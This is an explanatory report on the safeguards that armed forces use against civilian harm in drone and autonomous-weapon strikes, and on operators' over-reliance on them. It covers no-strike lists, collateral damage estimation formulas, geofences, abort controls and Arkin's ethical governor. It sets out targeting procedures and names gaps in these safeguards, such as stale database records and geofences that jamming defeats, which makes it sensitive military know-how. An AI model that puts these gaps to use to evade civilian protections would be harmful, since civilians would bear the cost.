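# Safeguards against civilian harm on military robots, and operators' over-reliance on them

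## What the safeguards are and what over-reliance means

Armed forces increasingly strike with partly autonomous weapons, including armed drones, loitering munitions (small aircraft that circle over an area until they dive onto a target) and air-defence batteries that can fire without a human command. To protect civilians, they use safeguards with these weapons and with the software that proposes targets. A safeguard may be a database of hospitals and schools, a forecast of civilian deaths, software that spots people in video, or a switch that calls off a weapon in flight. Over-reliance means that the people in charge check less for themselves than they should because the safeguard is there. Psychologists have long studied this problem in cockpits and control rooms, but how far it extends to targeting, and how much it harms civilians, is still disputed.

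### A strike, step by step

Suppose the crew of an armed drone is looking for a truck-mounted rocket launcher on the edge of a town. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* divides such a strike into six steps, informally called the "kill chain": find, fix, track, target, engage, and assess.

Suppose a drone's camera picks up something warm and truck-sized between two buildings. The object is only a potential target at this stage. If the drone carries a civilian detector, which is software that marks people in the sensor image, the detector is already running on the same feed. The crew then uses more sensors to identify the object and find its exact position. Staff first sort it as friendly, hostile or neutral, then establish the type of vehicle and, if they can, its intent. Someone has to keep the object in view from the start of identification, and if the crew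 loses it, identification starts again.

Most of the formal safeguards belong to the approval step, which can be the longest of the six. Staff in the air operations centre check the location against the no-strike list, a database of places protected by law or policy. They also check the restricted target list, which holds lawful targets that forces may attack only under stated limits or with higher approval. They then prepare a collateral damage estimate, which forecasts the harm to nearby civilians and civilian objects, and match a weapon to the target. The databases and software provide information, but people have to run the searches, read the results and decide.

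The operator then confirms that the target is hostile and releases the weapon. Air Force doctrine treats the weapon's flight as part of the same step, but the distinction matters because a civilian may walk into the street after release. A geofence, a boundary programmed into the weapon or its control software, can block an attack outside a permitted area without human intervention. An abort control works only if a person is watching and the radio link holds. A loitering munition that finds no target may destroy itself without an operator's command. After the strike, sensors return to the site to assess the damage, which can inform a second strike but can't help anyone already hurt.

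For strikes that the Air Force plans in advance, detailed planning generally begins 72 hours before the day of execution, but an unplanned target may leave only minutes for the same checks. An armed drone shortens the process further because the aircraft that detects the target can also attack it. Finding and identifying the target become nearly a single step, and approval and weapon release may follow without lengthy coordination. According to the doctrine, staff in a hurry give less thought to fuse settings and the direction of attack, and may have to use whatever munition is already in the air, which can raise the risk of collateral damage.

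### Which machines, and which software

A military robot is an armed machine that automates part of the work of finding, selecting or striking a target. The definition is deliberately broad because the machine's share of the work varies even within a single weapon. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American air-defence systems with similar settings, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS. An operator can identify each radar track manually, or let the system do it from the track's position, speed and electronic emissions. At a further setting, the system picks out the threats and a person fires. At the highest setting, the system fires by itself on anything that meets preset criteria, and the person can only halt it. The civilians at risk from these systems are mostly people aboard airliners.

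Decision-support systems are software that gathers data and recommends targets or actions to a person, who decides. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) distinguishes them from autonomous weapons, which select and engage targets without human intervention. That distinction makes sense for drafting treaties, but a study of reliance should cover both, because a commander who launches a loitering munition and an officer who approves a name on a screen may both be trusting a machine's identification that they have not checked. Examples of decision-support systems include Israel's Lavender, which nominated suspected members of armed groups in Gaza as targets, and the American Maven Smart System, which US forces reportedly used in 2026 to identify targets in Iran and help select the munitions. Such software also reduces the number of people involved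 in targeting. According to Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin's *What is Human in Judgment* (2026), a US Army corps with Maven and twenty people performed comparably to a targeting cell that needed more than two thousand during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

Many of the documented failures, including the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, Iran, involve crewed aircraft or cruise missiles. They are still relevant to robots because the no-strike list, the damage estimate and the approval all come before the choice of weapon has any effect. An outdated entry on the list misleads staff in the same way whether a pilot, a missile or a drone carries out the order. These cases provide no evidence of how well a detector or geofence inside a munition works, or how the munition's operator behaves when using it.

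### The duties the safeguards serve

The law of war places its duties on people, and a safeguard is one means of meeting them. *Additional Protocol I* (1977), a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, sets out the main ones:

- Distinction: the parties must direct their operations only against military objectives. If there is doubt whether a house or a school is serving military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.
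- Proportionality: an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".
- Precautions: under Article 57, those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, and must choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm.
- Cancellation: the same article obliges the attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.

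The encyclopedia article *Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions* reports that 175 states had ratified the treaty by June 2025. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel has not signed. This matters less because customary law binds states regardless of ratification. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, a legal reference from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, cites matching customary rules alongside Article 57.

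The duty to cancel bears most directly on reliance, because it continues after a strike has passed every check against lists and estimates. Diakonia, a Swedish aid organisation that publishes guidance on the law of war, says attackers cannot rely only on earlier estimates of civilian harm and must take account of changes on the ground. How much checking is "feasible" depends on circumstances, including time. Human Rights Watch argues that an army cannot use lack of time as an excuse if its own choice of software caused it. That is an advocate's reading of a word that can be interpreted in several ways, but without some such limit, the duty would require less checking each time an army adopted a faster system.

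A no-strike list also does not exactly match what the law protects. In a comment that NATO (2016) published with its targeting doctrine, a member state points out that a place may be listed for policy reasons alone, so attacking a listed place does not always violate the law. More importantly for civilians, a hospital keeps its legal protection even if it is not on the list.

### Complacency, bias and aversion

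Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its reliability and the stakes warrant. For example, an operator with four video feeds is complacent if they stop looking at the one with the civilian detector, even though the detector is known to overlook people under trees. The term describes how people check, so it applies even if the operator is lucky enough to get through the whole war without an accident. An operator who checks as often as the risk warrants will still sometimes miss something, so a civilian death does not prove complacency.

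Automation bias is the habit of relying on a system's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. For example, an analyst might read "launcher" on the screen and never open the second camera view. Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments, treats complacency and automation bias as overlapping results of where people direct their attention, and finds them in both experts and novices.

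Bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the operator follows the system's wrong advice. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries misclassified coalition aircraft. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that in some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was in semi-automatic mode and a human operator confirmed the engagement of a misidentified track. In an omission error, the operator fails to act on a problem because the system raised no alert. Suppose a clinic opened last month in a former warehouse. Military staff search the no-strike list, find no entry at those coordinates, and look no further.

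Trusting a silent safeguard is therefore an omission error, and it is easy to overlook, because nothing on the screen is false. Wrong advice at least can clash with what an operator sees. Silence clashes with nothing. It also means something different for each device:

| Safeguard | Who or what applies it | The reassuring result | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-strike list | Staff, from a database | No entry at the location | Nobody entered the hospital, or its coordinates are wrong |
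| Restricted target list | Staff, from a database | No entry for the target | Nobody recorded a limit that ought to apply |
| Collateral damage estimate | Staff, with software | A low figure | People arrived after the estimate |
| Civilian detector | Software on the sensor feed | No warning | People are indoors or under cover |
| Geofence | Weapon or control software | No block | Civilians are inside the permitted area |
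| Abort control | A person, over a radio link | No abort | Nobody is watching, or the link is down |
| Self-destruct device | The weapon | No live munition reported | The device failed and the munition lies unexploded |

The damage estimate is the odd one out, since a low figure is advice, and acting on a wrong one is a commission error.

Some invented figures make the stakes concrete. Of 1,000 planned strikes, let 200 have civilians close by. A crew that looks for itself notices them in 80 per cent of those cases and overlooks them in 40. Now add a detector with a miss rate of 10 per cent, a miss being silence when civilians are there. If the crew goes on looking as before, and its mistakes are independent of the detector's, only 4 cases slip past both. If the crew stops looking whenever the detector is silent, 20 do. That is worse than 4 but better than 40, so here over-reliance wastes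 most of the further gain and the detector still helps. Start instead with a careful crew that overlooks only 10 cases unaided, and the same detector with the same relaxation doubles the number to 20. Whether a safeguard protects civilians on balance thus depends on how good the human checks were beforehand, as well as on how far they slacken. (Independence is generous: a roof hides people from the crew and the detector alike.)

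Algorithm aversion is the opposite failure, rejecting a system's advice when following it would have been right. A detector that gives many false alarms, warning of civilians who are not there, makes this more likely because the crew may dismiss a true warning too. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin cite the shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988 as an example. The AEGIS system aboard the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew rejected the identification and fired, killing nearly 300 people. The example fits imperfectly, because Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita describe a crew under extreme stress that did not seem to recognise the information, and a crew can hardly distrust information it has not taken in.

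### What each kind of evidence can show

Doctrine and design documents describe what staff ought to do and what a device is for. The Air Force manual assigns the review of the no-strike list to particular people at a particular step, but it can't show how often a tired team skips that step. Technical tests measure miss and false-alarm rates, but only under test conditions. Human Rights Watch argues that simulations and trials show only some of how AI systems fail, and that data from one war may be the wrong test for another. Neither kind of source shows how people use the safeguard in practice.

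Accident investigations give the closest view of what operators did, often minute by minute. But they follow disasters, so they leave out the strikes that an alert soldier stopped. Disasters also have more than one cause, which makes it hard to tell how much operators' trust in the system contributed. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory body, reviewed the Patriot incidents in 2005 and found that a series of human and machine failures had combined.

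Experiments can isolate trust because the researcher decides when the machine is wrong. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin had 236 West Point cadets classify aircraft as friendly or hostile within seven or ten seconds, gave them advice from an "algorithm" or a "human analyst", and let them change their answer. The researchers counted switching to the algorithm's wrong advice as automation bias and refusing its correct advice as aversion. The stakes were low, since the reward was a little course credit and no one could die. Cadets who received no advice also had no chance to revise their answer, so the experiment measures commission errors and aversion but cannot detect the omission error that a no-strike list encourages.

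Audits of remedies can establish whether an army wrote the policy, trained the staff and kept the records, but they rarely assess whether anyone checked a target more carefully as a result.

Wartime testimony and strike records describe real decisions in which people died, but the witnesses are few, often anonymous, and not a random sample. These accounts also conflict with the experiments. Human Rights Watch cites reporting by +972 Magazine that Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's nominations, in many cases only confirming that the target was male. Yet the study *Black Box Warfare* (abstract reproduced in Schneier, *AI for Military Support*, 2026) gave 2,015 Israeli military personnel a replica of a real targeting system and found strong algorithm aversion, especially where the expected collateral damage was high. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin think the early accounts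 of seconds-long decisions were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels its commanders had accepted. If so, part of what looks like operator bias was command policy, which an experiment on individual soldiers would not detect.

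## No-strike lists and civilian-harm estimates in military doctrine

Much of that command policy is written down. The fullest public account of the American rules is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction to everyone in the US forces who lists protected places or estimates civilian harm. Such rules apply to drones as well as crewed aircraft. In a lawsuit over drone strikes, a Pentagon lawyer wrote to Manes, a lawyer for the plaintiffs, that the military generally treats weapons fired by drones "identically to weapons fired by other aircraft" (Manes, 2010).

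The 2015 text is no longer in force. A classified edition has replaced it, according to Defense Daily, a trade newspaper. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, writes that the Pentagon has since scrapped its policies for reducing civilian harm and abolished the related posts. The instruction is therefore a better guide to how the system should work than to what staff do now.

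American allies use similar tools under their own rules. Under NATO's 2016 doctrine, the North Atlantic Council, the alliance's governing body, decides what goes on the no-strike list for NATO operations. The French joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), presents the damage estimate as a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework. In a later edition of NATO's *AJP-3.9*, the United States objects that the alliance defines "target" too broadly and reserves the right to follow American doctrine in joint operations, so allied forces in the same operation may follow different rules.

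### How a place gets on the list

American staff draw no-strike lists from the Modernized Integrated Database, which records both military targets and protected places. Each place has a five-digit code for its function, such as 43410 for a hospital or 49730 for a private home. To start a list for a country, staff search for a core set of codes, including those for medical facilities, schools, refugee camps and dams. Because the search relies on these codes, it would miss a clinic in a building that the database still records as a warehouse.

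The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide protected facilities into two categories. Category I, the more sensitive, includes embassies, places of worship, the property of aid organisations, hospitals (including military ones), schools, refugee camps and prisons, as well as dams and chemical plants whose destruction could flood or poison civilians. Category II includes homes, markets, stadiums, power stations, police stations and food stores. The core of the no-strike list is typically Category I. An ordinary block of flats may not be on the list, so the people inside would depend on the damage estimate for protection.

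Intelligence agencies, military units, allied forces and other government departments can nominate places for the no-strike list. A good nomination gives the site's name, function and outline, its coordinates and their accuracy, and if possible how many people work there and when. The location has to be as precise as a military target's, because software plots the entries on a map and measures distances from them. The instruction therefore ranks sources of coordinates, with precisely surveyed stereo images at the top, and warns that images with a resolution of 5 or 10 metres are too coarse for the software.

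The Defense Intelligence Agency then checks that the code fits the place and looks for typical errors, such as coordinates for the city centre instead of the building, or two identification numbers for one hospital. If a place is in danger, the command may list it before anyone has finished verifying it. That is sensible, since leaving a place off the list may lead to deaths, which are worse than the delay to a strike that a mistaken entry may cause.

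The head of the combatant command, the headquarters responsible for a region such as the Middle East, gives final approval. Staff should first consult military lawyers, civil affairs officers and allied liaison officers. Later reviews may cover only additions and deletions, on the reasoning that staff have already verified the original entries. This saves labour, but it builds reliance on earlier checks into the procedure, and a building can change after its entry is verified.

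The instruction sets the order in which analysts look for protected places, since they can't survey a whole country at once. They look first near existing targets. Without a target list or a designated search area, they start with the national capital, move on to regional capitals, and then take cities in order of population, leaving places with fewer than 20,000 people until last. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009), an earlier edition, warns commands in a footnote that records for countries outside the intelligence priorities may be less detailed.

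### Loss of protection and restricted targets

A school that stores weapons can lose its protection and become a lawful target. A hospital can too, but only after the attacker has given a warning, with a reasonable time limit where appropriate, and the enemy has ignored it. Staff add a second database record with a military code, move the site from the no-strike list to a target list, and note the time and reason. Normally only the regional commander or a delegate can approve the change. Forces may skip the paperwork if intelligence confirms the military use and the strike cannot wait, or if troops are taking fire from the building.

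The procedure for restoring protection is less secure. The Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend periodic reviews of a place that has lost its protection. If it shows no sign of returning to its former use after 12 months, commands should have its record as a protected place removed, which leaves only its record as a military target. An analytic centre should keep the removed entry under review. But if the place was a school and pupils return in the thirteenth month, a search of the active records will still show a military target until an analyst notices the change.

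The restricted target list contains lawful targets with restrictions on attacking them. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018), the general American doctrine on targeting, an entry might rule out cluster munitions or require consultation with a particular agency. Many of the reasons have little to do with civilians. The doctrine's example is a mobile-phone mast that the enemy uses, where destroying it could also cut off American forces' calls. Each entry records the restriction, the reason for it and the person who can approve an attack. Under the doctrine, entries on the no-strike list are not targets, and staff must keep the two lists separate.

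In vetting, intelligence agencies check whether a proposed target has the function listed in its database record. The Joint Chiefs of Staff make vetting optional and advise against vetting every target, because that would overload the agencies and take attention from the cases with the highest risk of error. The commander decides which targets are risky enough to vet, and may attack regardless of what the agencies find. Every target does need validation, which tests it against the commander's objectives, the law of war and the rules of engagement (the orders that state when forces may fire). But validation may start from the same database record, so a target can pass if the record is wrong and nobody suspects it.

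### The five levels of a damage estimate

A collateral damage estimate starts with the weapon's collateral effects radius, the distance within which the risk to civilians or their buildings is above a set threshold. Staff draw this radius around the aimpoint, or around the outline of the whole target, and look for civilian objects inside. If there are none, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. If there are any, the estimate is "high" and staff go to the next level, where they look more closely, usually with a more restricted choice of weapon. A strike can still be allowed after a "high" result at an early level.

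The radius allows for inaccuracy as well as for the explosion. Analysts combine how far the weapon may land from its aimpoint with how far the target may be from its recorded position. Each error is given as a distance that covers 90 per cent of cases. The combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares, so errors of 6 and 8 metres give √(6² + 8²) = 10 metres. The published tables add this to the reach of the fragments, debris or blast.

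At Level 1, the longest of the five levels, the analyst confirms that the target has been positively identified and that the rules of engagement allow an attack, and checks whether the site also serves civilians. The analyst uses recent images and the no-strike list to search for civilian objects within a radius large enough for almost any conventional weapon in the American inventory. The analyst also assesses whether the strike could release toxic chemicals, start an uncontrollable fire or cause a flood.

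At Level 2, staff consider only guided munitions and use the largest radius in that class. At Level 3, they choose a particular warhead and fuze. The threshold at all of these levels is a 10 per cent chance of a serious wound to an unprotected person standing in open country in a summer-weight uniform.

At Level 4, guided bombs must generally explode inside the target building or underground, so that walls or earth stop most of the fragments. Staff assume that civilians are indoors and that the main danger to them is a collapsing building. The radius therefore depends on how the neighbouring buildings are constructed, and the threshold is 1 per cent structural damage from blast. The assumption does not hold for civilians at a known outdoor gathering, such as a football match. If they are within the Level 3 radius, the case must go to Level 5, where staff estimate the number of casualties.

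Each restriction protects civilians but hinders the mission in some way. A delayed fuze may do less damage to the target, and a required direction of attack may take the aircraft closer to air defences. Commanders therefore have a reason to prefer a "low" estimate at an early level, because it leaves them more choice.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented, because the actual radii and population figures are in separate tables. An armed drone is to attack a rocket store. A three-storey block of flats stands 40 metres from the aimpoint, and a school with a playground is 120 metres away.

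| Level | Weapon under test | Radius | Flats at 40 m | School at 120 m | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any conventional weapon | 800 m | Inside | Inside | High |
| 2 | Any guided bomb | 350 m | Inside | Inside | High |
| 3 | One guided bomb, exploding on the surface | 250 m | Inside | Inside | High |
| 3 | The same bomb with a delayed fuze | 100 m | Inside | Outside | High |
| 4 | The same bomb, exploding inside the store | 50 m | Inside | Outside | High |

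The delayed fuze takes the school out of the danger area, but the flats remain inside, so the analyst has to estimate casualties. The Joint Chiefs of Staff give this formula:

Casualties = (affected floor area in square feet ÷ 1,000) × (people per 1,000 square feet) × (casualty factor)

The block of flats measures 100 by 50 feet (about 30 by 15 metres) and has three floors, which makes 15,000 square feet. About 60 per cent of it lies within the 50-metre radius, so the affected area is 9,000 square feet. The casualty factor is either 1, if any part of the building falls in the inner half of the radius (here 25 metres), or 0.25, if the building reaches only the outer half. This block reaches only the outer half, so its factor is 0.25.

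Suppose the population table gives one person per 1,000 square feet by day and four by night. The daytime estimate is 9 × 1 × 0.25 = 2.25, which the analyst rounds up to 3. The nighttime estimate is 9 × 4 × 0.25 = 9. With a commander's limit of 5, the result is "low" only if the drone attacks by day.

Now suppose that displaced families have moved in since the table was compiled, and three times as many people are at home during the day. The no-strike list hasn't changed, and the building looks the same from above. The calculation becomes 9 × 3 × 0.25 = 6.75, which rounds to 7, so the daytime strike is over the limit as well.

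### When approval moves up the chain

Under the 2015 rules, the commander's limit was called the non-combatant casualty cut-off value, and the rules of engagement for each operation set it. If the estimate was over the limit by day, by night and during special events such as a market, the strike needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated that authority. Some targets needed approval from higher in the chain of command even when the estimate was low, for example because a strike might release chemicals or have serious political consequences.

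The limits varied widely. Defense Daily reports a limit of 30 in the 2003 Iraq war. Peter Gersten, a former deputy commander of the campaign against Islamic State, told the newspaper that the limit for a strike on Osama bin Laden would also be 30, but that for a low-level enemy commander it was typically zero. When he needed a higher limit, he said, he would wake General Lloyd Austin, then the head of Central Command, to ask for 15, and "100 times out of 100" Austin told him to do what he thought best. This is one officer's recollection, but if it is typical of urgent strikes, asking a superior led to a pause and a conversation but never stopped an attack.

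The Pentagon dropped the cut-off values in 2018. A spokesman told the newspaper that they had been neither effective nor useful. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a limit of zero went far beyond what the law requires and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, a group that investigates civilian deaths, said there was strong evidence that lower limits led to less harm. Both may be right, because a limit can save people near the target while prolonging a war that kills people elsewhere.

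### What the estimate leaves out

The Joint Chiefs of Staff caution that the results are not "ground truth", and that nobody should present a Level 5 figure as a precise casualty count. They evidently expected people to trust the number too much. The method has many exclusions. It assumes that the weapon works, so if the delayed fuze in the example fails and the bomb explodes on the surface, the school is in danger. It leaves out people whose presence cannot be predicted, such as pedestrians and passing drivers. Cannon and small rockets fired directly from aircraft need no formal estimate.

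Civilian-harm estimates also leave out secondary explosions. In March 2017, an American strike on two snipers in West Mosul set off explosives that Islamic State had placed in the building, and more than 100 civilians died. According to documents that Defense Daily cites, the general who approved the strike did not know that civilians were there, and bad weather had prevented video surveillance for the two days before.

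The estimate counts civilians around a military target, and those inside if staff have classed the place as "dual-use", meaning that it serves both military and civilian purposes. If staff believe a building is purely military, the estimate counts nobody inside except known human shields. This omission is less obvious, but it matters more for the question of reliance. If the rocket store in the example is really a clinic, the correctly calculated estimate is still 3 and leaves out every patient.

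Most collateral damage incidents result from misidentified targets, according to a footnote in the 2015 instruction. Crootof cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents that attributed half of the civilian harm in Afghanistan to misidentification. Identification is the first question at Level 1 of the instruction, but the analyst only has to confirm that someone else has answered it. A low estimate therefore isn't evidence that the target is correct, though a busy commander could easily take it that way.

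The accuracy of the estimates in other cases is hard to judge. Larry Lewis, who worked on a study of civilian casualties for the Joint Staff, told Defense Daily that predicted and actual harm differ, and that the Pentagon needs statistics to calibrate its tools. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting analyst, said that nobody checks forecast deaths against actual ones, and that his team used old census figures for Iraq in 2003. The Pentagon replied that it updates the method with data from strikes, but that civilian deaths have too many causes for statistics on a single tool to be practical. The point about causes is fair, but it does not explain why the Pentagon could not compare forecasts with outcomes.

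When time is short, an aircrew or a controller on the ground can make an even simpler "field" estimate from the same tables, usually by word of mouth. The Joint Chiefs of Staff call this a degraded mode that can increase the risk, and require at least one certified analyst in the approval chain.

### Sites that aid organisations report

In several recent wars, aid organisations have told armed forces where their clinics and convoys are through humanitarian notification systems, also known as deconfliction systems. Typically, an organisation sends a building's coordinates, or a convoy's route and timetable, to a United Nations office or a military liaison office, which passes them on to the forces. The purpose is to make sure the attacker knows about sites and vehicles that the law already protects.

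On the American side, a reported building should end up in the same database as any other protected place. The Joint Chiefs of Staff expect to receive information by fax, telephone, e-mail or in person. People without access to the database send their details to a coordinator, who enters them. Staff then verify the site, the command approves the entry, and subordinate units receive the updated list. In their instruction, the Joint Chiefs also ask for the expected length of occupancy, which is useful when an aid agency rents a building for six months. The process is weakest between the e-mail and the database, because the aid organisation may get a reply confirming receipt but cannot look up the entry to check the coordinates.

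Convoys are harder to protect with a no-strike list because they move, and the automated procedures in the 2015 instruction work with fixed coordinates. A liaison officer has to give the route and timetable to the people who control strikes that day, and they have to tell the drone crews. Notification has failed to protect both buildings and vehicles. Médecins Sans Frontières had reported the location of its hospital in Kunduz before an American aircraft attacked it in 2015, and World Central Kitchen had coordinated its convoy's movements with the Israeli army before drones struck the cars in Gaza in 2024.

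### From the database to the drone

The director of a clinic that opened last month in a former warehouse might e-mail its coordinates to a liaison office. The no-strike list would then protect the patients from a drone strike only if five assumptions held.

The first condition is that the clinic has a record on the no-strike list. Somebody has to read the director's e-mail, enter the clinic under a medical code and draw its outline. If the director never writes, an analyst has to find the clinic, which could take a long time in a small town.

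The record also has to be current. The Joint Chiefs of Staff say that the images behind a damage estimate should be no more than 90 days old, or 180 if a commander waives the limit and nothing suggests a change, but a footnote adds that this sets no standard for refreshing the database. Staff can therefore look at a new photograph with an old label. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that the United States has built up its target lists over decades, and that people normally review each target 24 to 48 hours before a strike. A reviewer who cannot compare the latest image with an older one may see no reason to doubt the label. Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* is a legal analysis of the attack on a school in Minab, where an outdated military code remained in the strike plan. It argues that targeting officers, lawyers and commanders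 share the duty to verify an inherited record with the agency that supplied it.

Next, the entry has to be linked to the target record. Suppose the database lists the same building twice, once as an enemy warehouse and once as a clinic, with a different number and a location 60 metres away. Comparing identification numbers would not reveal the conflict. To prevent this, the instruction requires accurate outlines, a search for duplicates and a new comparison of the lists whenever one of them changes.

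The strike cell, the team that directs the attack, must then have the updated list loaded. Most American units get it directly from the database and can display it as a layer on their digital maps. Allied units without a connection depend on e-mails, web pages or messages, so they may have an outdated version. The Joint Chiefs of Staff warn that any delay in sending out changes increases the risk to civilians. Even an up-to-date layer only marks the clinic on a map and, unlike a geofence, does not block the attack.

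Finally, someone has to consult the list. The instruction requires staff to check every target against the latest version before an attack, including targets that appear at short notice. It also makes analysts, controllers, weapon operators and commanders responsible for spotting protected places nearby, so several people should have a chance to notice the clinic. But a drone crew that receives an approved target may assume that the strike cell has searched the list, while the strike cell assumes that the analysts who prepared the target have done so.

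A procedure can be unreliable even if each assumption behind it usually holds. If each of the five assumptions independently holds in 95 per cent of cases, all five hold in only about 77 per cent (0.95⁵). The 95 per cent is an invented figure, and the failures may not be independent, since an overworked staff may well be late with both the updates and the checks.

A failure at any of these points can leave the person searching with no entry, which is also the result when there is no clinic. How reassuring that result is depends on how thoroughly someone has surveyed the area beforehand. Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 proposed targets are really clinics, in both the capital and the countryside, but the list includes 95 per cent of the clinics in the capital and only half of those in the countryside. After a search of the list, one unlisted clinic remains per 1,000 proposed targets in the capital,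 and ten remain in the countryside. The staff officer sees the same empty result in both places unless the system also shows when an analyst last surveyed the area.

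## Safeguards built into weapons: designs and test results

A no-strike list protects a clinic only if someone consults it. Engineers can build part of that check into the weapon or its fire-control computer, so that it runs automatically before every shot. The simplest devices compare a position or the time with a stored limit. More complex ones are designed to recognise people, hospitals or Red Cross emblems near the target, and one design applies the law of war as a series of programmed rules. The most complete measurements are discouraging. They cover one of the simpler devices, a fuze that destroys bomblets that fail to explode on impact.

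### Limits of area, time and target type

A computer can enforce an area limit by comparing the target's coordinates with a stored map and blocking the shot if the target is in a forbidden zone. The US Army used this method in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Human Rights Watch's *Coalition Conduct in the Ground War*, the Third Infantry Division programmed its artillery with 12,700 no-strike sites, including schools, mosques and hospitals, and crews could fire on them only with a manual override. Officers tried to keep strikes 500 metres away from these sites, but sometimes cut the distance to 300 metres.

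The lock protected only listed buildings, not the residential streets between them. American ground forces fired cluster shells and rockets, which each scatter dozens or hundreds of bomblets, into several residential neighbourhoods. In Nadir, a slum in the city of al-Hilla, local elders counted 38 dead and 156 injured from an attack on 31 March 2003, though some of these people may have been hurt later by unexploded bomblets. British gunners had no-fire zones that, according to one of their colonels, nobody could hit even by calling for fire, but British bomblets also killed people in their homes in Basra.

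A geofence inside a flying weapon also depends on accurate data about the weapon's position. If that data comes from satellite navigation, an enemy who jams or falsifies the signal can put the weapon on the wrong side of the boundary.

Time limits keep a weapon from attacking long after staff last checked the area for civilians. If staff find a road empty and a loitering munition then circles above it for an hour, civilians have an hour to arrive. A ten-minute limit shortens that time, but the crew may have to launch again.

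Some weapons use sensors to limit the type of target they attack. The American SADARM artillery shell releases two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles. A submunition that finds one fires a slug through its armour, and one that doesn't should destroy itself. The Third Infantry Division reported that 121 of these shells destroyed 48 pieces of equipment in Iraq. That figure measures how well the weapon kills tanks, not how many of the remaining submunitions destroyed themselves or whether any hit a civilian lorry. The limit is most useful against an enemy with tanks, since civilians don't drive them, and much less useful against fighters in pickup trucks.

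*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand the duty of distinction and ignore how forces develop and deploy these weapons. Limits on what a weapon can attack, and where, are a good reason to take the argument seriously. A munition that can attack only armoured vehicles in an empty stretch of desert does not need to tell a farmer from a soldier, but its safety then depends on whether the people who judged the desert empty were right.

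### Calling off an attack

The design of an abort control, or wave-off, determines what happens if the radio link fails. A weapon that needs the operator's command to strike will not attack, while one that the operator must actively stop will go ahead unless engineers have programmed it to break off when it loses the signal.

Every Ukrainian drone company that spoke to *Military Times* left the final decision to an operator, according to *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026). Ihor Matviyuk, the director of one of the companies, Aero Center, said that this was "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow".

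Even with a working link, an operator may have very little time to abort an attack. In an invented example, a loitering munition starts its dive 600 metres from the target at 60 metres per second, so it hits after 10 seconds. The video reaches the operator half a second late, the operator takes 3 seconds to notice a child and decide, the command takes another half second, and the munition needs 2 seconds to steer clear. The total is 6 seconds, so the operator can't save anyone who comes into view during the last 360 metres. If the operator is also watching another screen and takes 6 seconds to react, the total is 9 seconds, and the child has to be visible in the first second of the dive. Knowing that a console has an abort button is therefore not enough to judge how much protection the button gives.

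### Arkin's ethical governor

In about 2009 the roboticist Ronald Arkin and two colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology built a prototype of what they called an ethical governor, with funding from the US Army Research Office. The name comes from the governor on a steam engine, which keeps the engine's speed within safe bounds. The program sits between a robot's control software and its weapons. When the control software proposes a lethal action, the governor makes a sequence of checks:

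1. It turns sensor data and the mission map into logical statements, such as "the target is inside the kill zone" or "the target is near a medical facility". The target's identification has to reach a level of certainty that staff set before the mission.
2. It compares these statements with every active prohibition. Prohibitions from the law of war sit in a long-term store, which people can alter only with a special two-key permission, while the rules of engagement for the mission sit in a short-term store. If the proposed attack violates a single prohibition, the governor blocks it.
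3. It looks for an obligation to attack, such as an order to engage enemy convoys. Without one, the robot may not fire even if no rule forbids it.
4. It searches through the available weapons and release positions for the combination that should do the least harm while still destroying the target. It compares that harm with a table in which more important targets justify more collateral damage. If every combination does too much harm, the governor blocks the attack.

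If an attack passes, the weapon can fire. If it doesn't, the governor reports which rule stood in the way.

The team demonstrated the program in a simulator. In one scenario, an armed drone found enemy troops at a funeral inside its kill zone. The governor blocked the attack because the cemetery counted as a cultural landmark. In another, an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a crowded block of flats and a taxi. The governor found a release position for a 500-pound bomb that spared both buildings. People in the taxi might still die, but the governor allowed this risk because the table permitted a low level of collateral damage for that target.

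These scenarios tested whether the program applied its rules correctly to facts the simulator supplied. The program's designers said they were assuming that a robot would be able to identify targets accurately in war, which is the harder problem. If the map records a clinic as a warehouse, the statement about a medical facility never appears, and the governor can carry out all four checks correctly and still clear the attack.

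The rules may also be harder to program than the demonstration suggests. *LAWS and the Law* (Schieman, 2024), a critique from the US military academy at West Point, names three obstacles: the variety of the rules, shifts in what their words mean, and the need to reason about a situation as a whole. For example, "near" may mean one distance for a hand grenade and another for a bomb, so even if a program can measure distances, someone must still choose which distance counts as near.

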